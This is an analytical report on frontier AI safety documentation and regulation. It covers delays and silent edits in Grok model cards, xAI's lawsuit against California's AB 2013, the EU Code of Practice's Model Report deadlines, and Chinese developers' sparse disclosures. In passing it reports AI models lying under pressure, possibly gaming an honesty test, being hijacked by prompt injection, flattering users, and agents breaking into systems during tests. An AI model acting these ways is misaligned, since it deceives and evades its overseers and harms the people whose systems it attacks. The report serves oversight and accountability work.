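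The card is a poor guide to the Grok 4 that people used in July. xAI gave no dates for its tests and wrote that it had evaluated the versions "now available to our customers". xAI credited much of the model's good behaviour to safety instructions in the system prompt, which it apparently added only in late August. One outside researcher reported that about a week after the card came out, Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions on making a nerve agent.

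xAI also edited the card without saying so. The first version named the UK AI Security Institute as the outside tester of Grok 4's hacking skills. A day or two later xAI removed the name but kept the conclusion, which it now credits to "third-party testing", and left the date at 20 August. There may be a harmless reason for this, but readers can't judge the work of an unnamed tester.

### Why xAI's thresholds say little about catastrophe

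In its framework, xAI set two conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. xAI uses MASK to judge the risk of losing control of a model.

In MASK, a model gets the same question twice, once with a reason to lie and once without. For example, a tester tells the model that it works in marketing for a zoo and asks whether the zoo has live mammoths. If the model says yes, but says no when asked neutrally, the yes counts as a lie.

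Critics objected that this test has little to do with catastrophic risk. The danger in losing control comes from a model that pursues its own aims, not from one that follows instructions to play a marketing role. A model with its own aims might recognise the test and answer honestly to pass. The limit is also very generous, because evasive answers do not count as lies. A model that lied on 49 questions out of 100, evaded 40 and answered 11 honestly would pass.

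The limit on restricted questions has a different weakness. A model that answers 1 in 25 of them meets the condition, but if each attempt were independent, someone who tried 17 wordings would have an even chance of getting an answer:

1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁷ ≈ 0.50

An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better still.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the framework of December 2025

One advantage of the thresholds was that outsiders could check them. About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. Its card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent on MASK, far above the 50 per cent limit. xAI had published the figure but had not acknowledged that it exceeded the limit. The watchdog AI Lab Watch noticed, and The Information reported that xAI had broken its own policy. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused the company of "trying to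 do so quietly".

xAI argued in the card that the result was no serious concern, because it did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant. It also considered the model less capable of causing harm than Grok 4. It is true that a coding model's lies about mammoths would hurt nobody. But the framework made no exception for coding models, and a model that writes and runs software has more ways to escape control than one that only chats.

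Breaking the policy had no legal consequences under SB 53, which was not yet in force. On 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) published a new framework written to comply with it. The company kept both thresholds, but wrote that for some releases the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". If xAI released another model that failed MASK, it could cite that sentence in its defence.

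### The Grok 4.20 card

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) bears the date 7 April 2026. By then Grok 4.20 was already available in the company's web and mobile apps, so xAI finished the card after the release. It did not give the release date, although SB 53 requires one, so readers can't calculate the lag from the card.

In other respects this was xAI's best card yet. It listed the model's languages, intended uses and a contact address, and referred to the company's framework. xAI had let outside evaluators test an early snapshot and run an alignment audit, in which an automated tool puts the model in invented situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. Grok 4.20 acted against its users' interests in 14 per cent of the relevant scenarios, compared with 23 per cent for Grok 4.

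Two other results were much worse than before. Grok 4.20 carried out 30 per cent of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, compared with 14 per cent for Grok 4. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions in a web page or email can hijack a model, attacks succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Grok 4. xAI may have set up the tests differently for the two models. It wrote that Grok 4.20, with its safeguards, did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models, but it left Grok 4's scores out of the table, so readers had to open the old card to see a reason to doubt that claim.

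### Grok 4.5 and the missing report

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it was available that day through the company's developer console, its coding tool Grok Build and the code editor Cursor, but not in the European Union. SpaceX and Tesla staff had been using it in a private beta since late June, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. The beta probably doesn't count as deployment under SB 53, since its purpose seems to have been testing.

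When Grok 4.5 launched, users had a price list and a chart comparing the model with its rivals. Forkast, a news site, reported no model card and no safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, so it came six days after launch, or later if the company posted it after that date.

SpaceXAI was probably still running some tests after the launch. The card includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of SpaceXAI's internal tests, and OpenAI did not release that model to the public until 9 July. That test measures usefulness in AI research, so it doesn't show whether SpaceXAI had finished its safety tests by 8 July.

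The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports the Midas Project's argument that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by not publishing a transparency report alongside Grok 4.5. The center has no obvious motive to exaggerate, since its director, Dan Hendrycks, defended xAI in 2025.

With the card at least six days late, the Midas Project has a strong case if Grok 4.5 is above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SpaceXAI has not published a figure for Grok 4.5. It did describe Grok 4.5's model family as "1.5T-scale", which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text:

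6 × (1.5 × 10¹²) × tokens = 10²⁶, which gives about 11 trillion tokens

The company has said that it trains its models on "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens", so Grok 4.5 could well be over the limit. But many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If Grok 4.5 uses a tenth of its parameters, it would need about 110 trillion tokens to reach the limit, though reinforcement learning also counts towards the total. Outsiders can't determine whether Grok 4.5 is over the limit, but SpaceXAI would find it awkward to argue that the law doesn't apply after publishing a framework for Grok to comply with it.

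### What the Grok 4.5 card left out

SpaceXAI wrote that the 22-page card's main purpose was to detail the model's capabilities, and the cyber and other safety sections begin on page 14. The company called Grok 4.5 "highly agentic", meaning good at working by itself, but left out the alignment audit and both AgentHarm and AgentDojo, the two tests of such work on which Grok 4.20 had done badly. It may have run them without publishing the results. It credited outside groups with several coding and office tests but named no outside safety tester.

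The card also omitted the list of languages, the contact address and any mention of SpaceXAI's safety framework. SB 53 lets a developer publish the required information in another document, so these omissions don't prove a violation. But the card alone probably wouldn't have met the law's requirements even if SpaceXAI had published it on 8 July.

The biology results are hard to interpret. SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" without stating the threshold. The model scored 65.5 per cent on the virology test. Grok 4's score of 60 per cent had contributed to the company's "highest concern" about that model, but the scores aren't strictly comparable because Grok 4 answered only the questions without images.

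The dishonesty rate fell from 43 per cent for Grok 4 to 27 per cent for Grok 4.20 and 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The change is a sensible answer to the mammoth problem, but it makes the test different from the one in the December framework. SpaceXAI also called the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", whereas in December it had made the MASK limit a condition for release.

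### The revision of 20 July

Six days later the company issued a revised card with the new date on the cover but no list of changes. These are the main differences:

| Part of the card | 14 July | 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws (CyberGym) | Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.0% because it refused | Claude Opus 4.8 scores 78.1%, from Anthropic's system card |
| Multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology and chemistry | Run with safeguards | Run without safeguards; scores unchanged |
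| Use of biology software | States that the usual weapons refusals and filters apply | Statement removed |
| False claims of finished work | Includes GPT-5.5 at 65% | GPT-5.5 removed |
| Answering questions by web search | Grok 4.5 scores 85.3% | Grok 4.5 scores 38.4% |
| A coding test, DeepSWE 1.1 | 44% is Grok 4.3's score | 44% is GLM 5.2's score |
| New material | | One coding test and three engineering tests |

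The CyberGym correction matters most for safety. In the first version, Grok 4.5 had the highest score of three models, at 80.4 per cent, and Opus 4.8 appeared incapable unless the reader saw the footnote about refusals. In the revised table, Grok 4.5 is third of six, behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The change to the description of the biology and chemistry questions also matters, because filters can hide what a model knows. A score of 90.9 per cent on the biology questions with safeguards on would suggest that the model knew even more, or that the safeguards did not block the questions. SpaceXAI changed the description but not the score, so the first description was probably wrong.

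The new web-search scores are probably a mistake, because they are identical to the scores for Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 on an unrelated database test one page earlier. The results for refusals, jailbreaks, self-harm and honesty did not change.

### Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date. However, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) claims that this model also came without a card. Both could be right if SpaceXAI posted the card a few hours after the launch.

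| Model | Release | Date on the card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.20 | Before the card | 7 April 2026 | Not stated |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 days |

The lag has shrunk a great deal since Grok 4. SB 53 and the criticism of Grok 4.5 are both plausible reasons, but the company has not explained the change.

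SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.6 card on 17 August and included a changelog. One entry covers corrected results on four tests, including those for hacking requests, self-harm and honesty. The changelog doesn't give the old figures, so anyone who relied on the first version would need a saved copy to see whether the corrections made the model look better or worse.

### The lawsuit against AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued Attorney General Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out the company's three arguments:

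- The law forces the company to speak, and discriminates against its viewpoint, in breach of the First Amendment.
- Publishing trade secrets destroys their value, so the state is taking the company's property without paying for it.
- The law is too vague for a developer to know what it must disclose.

The claim about trade secrets looks weak. The day after it sued, xAI attached a data disclosure "pursuant to" AB 2013 to its new safety framework, but the disclosure lists only very general sources, such as "publicly available Internet data". OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries too. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if the state accepts such general statements, xAI will struggle to show that the law exposes anything valuable. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated for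 the European launch of Grok 4.6, also gives the amount of data in broad ranges. The company's objection about older models is stronger. The law covers models released since January 2022, when developers had less reason to expect that they would have to disclose their data.

The free-speech argument matters more for safety reports, and its outcome depends on how strictly the judges review the law. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, under which a state needs a compelling reason and must restrict speech as little as possible. California replies that buyers need accurate information about AI products, and asks for the "rational basis" standard, which is much easier for a state to meet. The Supreme Court has allowed that standard for compelled disclosures that are "purely factual" and uncontroversial. xAI argues that this exception should cover only advertising or sales offers.

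The trial court chose an intermediate standard and refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the case was still pending in July 2026. That month the Knight Institute told the court in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs such laws because large technology companies control the information about how their systems work. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation also filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that he thought the courts would probably side with California. In April xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI Act, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta*.

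A ruling for the company on trade secrets or vagueness could end AB 2013 without doing much harm to SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. A broad free-speech ruling would be more serious, because the same reasoning could apply to SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Safety reports might even be easier to challenge in court than data summaries. A developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, unlike the size of a dataset, is partly an opinion on a disputed subject, so a court could decide that the exception for factual disclosures doesn't cover it. California could answer that SB 53 requires developers to report their own findings under their own frameworks but doesn't require any particular conclusion. It would also have a stronger interest to cite, because SB 53 is meant to prevent mass deaths, whereas the state defends AB 2013 as a way to help people choose a product.

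Even under the intermediate standard, California would have to justify each reporting requirement with evidence, and a developer that wanted to resist could ask a judge to suspend the requirement in the meantime. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5, so a suspension of a few months could cover several releases.

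## The European Union's Model Report and its permitted delay

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, a far more detailed document than SB 53 requires. This document, the Safety and Security Model Report, is due by the time they put a model on the European market. They may deliver it up to 15 business days late if they send an interim report and the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

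### A voluntary code behind a binding law

The AI Act itself does not mention a Model Report. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. This class covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

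Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led a group of independent experts in writing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which turns these general duties into specific promises. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety chapter includes the Model Report, which is separate from the training records that Annex XI of the Act requires. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

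The code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as an adequate way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A signatory that delivers a Model Report late therefore breaks its promise under the code, but doesn't automatically break the law. The delay gives the AI Office a good reason to ask how else the company is meeting its legal duties.

### What the report must contain

| Part of the Model Report | Main contents |
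|---|---|
| Model description | How the company built and trained the model, the versions it offers, the expected uses and the system prompt |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the remaining risks are acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how the company decided to release the model |
| Risks and safeguards | All relevant test results, how testers obtained and scored them, the safeguards and their limits, and plans for the next six months |
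| External reports | Reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason why no outside evaluator took part |
| Changes to the risk landscape | Anything about the model that affects risks more widely, such as a new training technique or written reasoning that people find harder to read |

The second part is close to a safety case. In the third part, the company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. With such samples, an official could have checked how xAI graded the lies in its honesty test.

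The company must also cover four risks in every assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, the code by Samwald and colleagues requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's published Frontier Governance Framework has no separate tiers for manipulation, so it appears to fall short of this requirement, unless OpenAI gave the AI Office a fuller version.

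### When the report is due and when it needs an update

The AI Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Google therefore could not have avoided this deadline by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" while giving it to free users. A launch outside the EU doesn't count, so SpaceXAI's July 2026 launch of Grok 4.5, which excluded the EU, did not make a Model Report due.

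The company does not need the AI Office's approval, or even its acknowledgement, before it releases the model. If the report arrives on release day, officials will read it while people are already using the model.

The company then has to keep the report up to date. These are the main deadlines:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks | It finishes a new risk assessment and the updated report before the changed model goes on the market |
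| An incident or a new discovery undermines those reasons | It finishes the update within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| The model remains among the company's most capable | It sends an update at least every six months, with some exceptions |
| The company approves any update | It gives the AI Office access within five business days |

Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog of what the company changed and why. SpaceXAI's revised Grok 4.5 card, which had no changelog, would not have met this requirement.

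The code is also clearer than SB 53 about changes that don't alter a model's weights. It lists extra tools and more computing power for each answer as possible reasons to update a Model Report. Google said its improved Deep Think mode ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, but that alone would not excuse the company from updating its report under the code. However, each company still judges whether a change is material. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users to be "fairly subtle", so it would probably have decided that no new Model Report was necessary.

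### How the 15-day delay works

The clause on late delivery is in Measure 7.7 of the safety chapter, and its stated purpose is to make it easier to bring a model to market. A company may use it only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim Model Report "without delay".

The interim report must include the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape. The company can submit the model description, the test results and the external reports later. On release day, the AI Office may therefore have the company's argument that the model is safe enough but little of the evidence for it.

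The text is slightly inconsistent about what the company may postpone. The general commitment requires the company to create the report before it places the model on the market, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says companies must submit it "prior to release". Measure 7.7, however, lets the company delay "providing" the report. This clause makes more sense as extra time for writing, because a company with a complete report would not need an interim one. Read strictly, though, it allows only the delivery to wait, and the report must be complete by release day.

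It does not give the company extra time for testing. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places the model on the market, and under Measure 4.2 it may go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. Heron, the invented chatbot, had four open items on its release day. If its maker had signed the code and Heron counted as a model with systemic risk, the clause would have helped with only one of them:

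| Open item | Could the company use the delay? |
|---|---|
| Biological-weapons test, not done | No. The risk assessment was incomplete, so the company should not have released Heron |
| Jailbreak results in a spreadsheet | Yes, to write them up, but the release committee still needed the results to judge the risk |
| Finished cybersecurity report | It has no need to. It can send the report to the AI Office on release day |
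| Refusal figures from an older checkpoint | No. The company can reuse old results only if they are still appropriate, and it had since trained Heron to refuse less |

The company could not remove the working attacks from the cybersecurity report before sending it. The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

### A dated example

Suppose the company had finished its tests and put Heron on the EU market on Monday 1 June 2026. If the count begins on the next business day, the dates are as follows:

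| Date in 2026 | Event | Business days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Last day for the company to approve the safety framework that applies to Heron | |
| 1 June | The company releases Heron and sends the interim report | 0 |
| 5 June | End of the first week | 4 |
| 12 June | End of the second week | 9 |
| 19 June | End of the third week | 14 |
| 22 June | Last permitted day for the full Model Report | 15 |

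The AI Office would receive the full report 21 calendar days after the release. Public holidays can lengthen the delay, and the code's glossary doesn't define a business day. If the company released Heron on 14 December 2026 and every day from 24 December to 1 January counted as a holiday, the report would be due on 13 January, 30 calendar days after the release.

Updates can take longer still. The AI Office normally gets access within five business days of the company's approval, but the clause allows a delay of up to 15 more, which seems to permit 20 business days, or four weeks, in total.

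Some documentation for 2025 releases came out later than a three-week limit would have allowed. Counting from 25 March, Google's last permitted day for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been 15 April. Its first model card came out one day after that deadline, and its dangerous-capability results came out 13 days after it. xAI's deadline for Grok 4 would have been the end of July, about three weeks before the date on its card. Neither card was a Model Report, and the code did not exist when Google released its model. The code would also have required both companies to explain in writing, on the day of release, why they considered the risks acceptable.

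### Whether the delay is a good idea

A Model Report takes a lot of work, and a company that has to finish one by launch day may write a thin report, or one with errors like those in the first Grok 4.5 card. A few extra weeks can produce a better report, and the regulator knows which parts are missing and when they are due. When Google wrote in April 2025 that its report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", nobody outside the company had a date to hold it to. Dates alone did not make US drug companies finish their trials on time, but the AI Office can respond quickly to a late report by no longer treating the company as acting in good faith when the company next asks for a delay.

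The extra time also has a limited effect on the regulator. The AI Office does not approve models before release, so even a punctual report would not have stopped a launch. Officials start to examine the evidence up to three weeks later than they otherwise would.

But three weeks is a long time when companies replace models quickly. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 only 35 days after Grok 4.5. If a company released models at that pace in the EU and always used the full delay, the AI Office would lack the complete evidence for 60 per cent of each model's time as the newest version. The code sets no limit on how often a company can use the clause.

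A more serious problem is that the interim report doesn't have to include test results or the date testing finished, so readers can't tell whether a company is late in writing up its tests or in completing them. A company that released a model with its biological tests half done could write a confident justification, complete the tests during the next three weeks and deliver a full report that looked normal. If the results were bad, it would have to withdraw the model or add safeguards after people had used it. Google's model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro also left it unclear whether the testing was late or only the writing.

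The AI Office could easily close this gap by requiring every interim report to list the tests, the checkpoint used in each one and the completion date. A company that had finished its tests could fill in the list in an hour. The AI Office could also explain what it means by "good faith", which the code leaves undefined. It could settle such questions in the taskforce of signatories it already chairs, which is meant to ensure that companies apply the code consistently.

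On balance, the clause is reasonable because it has an end date and requires the company to commit to its reasons at the start. But without the list of completed tests, it relies mainly on the company's honesty.

### What the public sees

The Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. A company must publish the summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but it may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards. The code sets no deadline for publishing it.

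Nobody has to announce that a company is using the delay. Officials can see that the report is missing, but customers, journalists and outside researchers cannot. California's SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the companies it also covers to publish a safety report by deployment. The AI Office could do more, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing the name of each model with an outstanding report and the date the full version is due.

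A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This exemption applies only if the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase it.

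OpenAI's decision not to document GPT-4.1 would have been harder to make under this rule. OpenAI could have compared the model with the more capable o3, but it would also have had to consider whether GPT-4.1 had weaker safeguards. It would then have had to justify its conclusion to the AI Office in a Model Report. This is a sensible compromise for regulators, who get the comparison in writing, but the public would still have had to trust OpenAI's conclusion.

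Under the exemption, the earlier model can serve as a safe point of comparison if the company released it before the code was published and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore compare a new model with one that never went through the code's full assessment.

### Who signed

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which commits it to delivering Model Reports. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

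Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. *AI Act*, an explainer by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, notes that the Commission has said it will check non-signatories more strictly. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it has no 15-day deadline because it never promised a Model Report. The AI Office would have to ask for the evidence it wants. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on the list of signatories either.

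### The Commission's powers and first requests

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that models on the market before the duties began have until 2027 to comply. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) sets out how the Commission can now demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures for newer models.

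The EU can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A fine of that size could make a company delay a launch to finish its paperwork.

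The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in Europe.

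One set of requests required more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office to explain how they were complying. The other concerned model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Mondaq reports that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A good Model Report should already cover security and independent testing, so the AI Office may have wanted to check what companies had told it, or may have found their reports not detailed enough.

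### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official saying that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

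The AI Office considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

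*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts some research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The code gives the Commission a better argument against companies that signed it, because they promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. They also promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents.

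In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

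Any case could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. By then, the company would probably have replaced the model many times.

### Whether the AI Office can check what it receives

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office enforces the law against definitions that the companies partly write themselves. A developer decides what "safe" means, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and doesn't have to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

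Her criticism applies less to signatories than to other companies. In a Model Report, a signatory must describe how it decided to release the model and how it scored its tests. It must also keep a record of key decisions in its risk assessment and give that record to the AI Office on request. But outsiders see none of this unless the company includes it in a public summary. The company also still sets its own tiers, much as OpenAI does under SB 53.

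An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, raises the related problem that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has made a start by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opening a channel for whistleblowers. It could check the random samples in a Model Report for grading errors and then repeat the most important tests itself. It would need the full report on time to do this in the first weeks after a release.

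## How often documents are missing: 857 Chinese releases and other counts

The cases so far each concern a model that somebody complained about, so they can't show how common missing documents are. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the firm found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine (1.1 per cent) had one by the day of launch.

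### What SemiAnalysis counted

The nine developers are Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis listed 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, noted when each first appeared in public, and searched the model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

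A result counted if it gave a figure or a substantial finding about a named model. It could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the developer had trained or tested the model for safety did not count, nor did a result for a different size or version of the same model.

Counting each size and version as a separate release lowers the overall share with a result. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest, SemiAnalysis would record one release with a result and seven without, or 12.5 per cent. The rule is defensible, because a small model may refuse fewer harmful requests than a large one. But it makes a developer that releases many sizes look worse than one that releases a single model, and SemiAnalysis warned readers not to use its figures to rank the companies on safety.

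The counts depend even more on what qualifies as a result. Chae and colleagues used a keyword search and found safety-specific fields in about 75 per cent of the Hugging Face cards they studied, but SemiAnalysis would not have counted a card that only warned of harmful content.

### How the categories add up

Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on a Russian security news site, gives a further figure: 16 models got their results after launch. With that number, the 857 releases divide as follows:

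| Group | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Result found, timing unexplained | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Unexplained remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

Of the 31 models with a result, nine had one by launch. The timing is known for only 16 of the other 22, so it isn't certain that all 22 results came late. SemiAnalysis may have been unable to date the remaining six documents. The 13 releases at the bottom of the table may be ones where the developer made a general statement about safety without giving a result, but that is a guess.

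For the 16 late results, the median lag was 42 days, the same as for xAI's Grok 4 card, and the longest was 349. The median makes Chinese developers look more punctual than they are, since it leaves out every model whose results never appeared. It also favours recent models, because SemiAnalysis stopped counting on 15 September 2026. A model released on 1 September, for example, could not have a recorded lag of more than 14 days.

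The published results were also narrow. Antipov reports that only four of the nine documents available at launch covered the model's behaviour, and only three documents included tests of hacking or biological risks. Among reasoning models, 93 per cent had no published result. According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of all three main dangers, which it lists as cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest.

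SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety documents for many of their major models, so they would almost certainly score higher than 3.6 per cent. They would also score well below 100 per cent if someone counted every small model and minor version since 2021 in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would count as late, and a Google report that covered a whole "model family" might count for only one model in it. The review therefore shows that Chinese developers publish very little safety documentation, but not how much less than their American rivals.

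### Tests that the public may never see

SemiAnalysis could only search for documents, so it could not tell whether a developer had kept its test results private or had never tested the model. Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers run tests they don't publish. According to Arab 48, DeepSeek says in a public document about its models and training that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests and is building internal systems to manage risk. The company also admits that it can't fully prevent its models from giving false information. Those statements would not count as results, but they make it unlikely that DeepSeek never tested anything.

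Chinese developers also face a government review that American ones don't. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* reports that the state usually takes two to five months to review a newly developed model, and two to three months to review a deployment. Developers must finish a model before submitting it. A Chinese chatbot may therefore have had more official scrutiny before launch than GPT-6 Astra, even if its developer published nothing.

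Chinese testing organisations also examine AI products. CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the ChinAI newsletter, lists new tests of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms companies use to build large models. In an earlier ChinAI comparison of three Chinese safety evaluations, CAICT's stood out for its regular updates.

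None of this fills the gap that SemiAnalysis found. A state review of a chatbot's answers may not test whether the model can help someone break into a computer network, and customers abroad can't read the review anyway. China also lacked a direct counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute, at least in mid-2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions, was founded in February 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

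### Rules for applications

The Chinese government takes severe risks seriously in its published guidance. On 14 September 2026 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, with oversight from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The committee warns that models might acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities, escape from isolated environments or repeatedly improve themselves. But the framework sets no mandatory thresholds for the most capable models.

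China's binding rules mostly cover AI applications, their content and their effects on users. They don't require frontier developers to assess a model's risks based on its capabilities, or to publish such an assessment. By contrast, California's SB 53 applies to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, whatever product it is used in.

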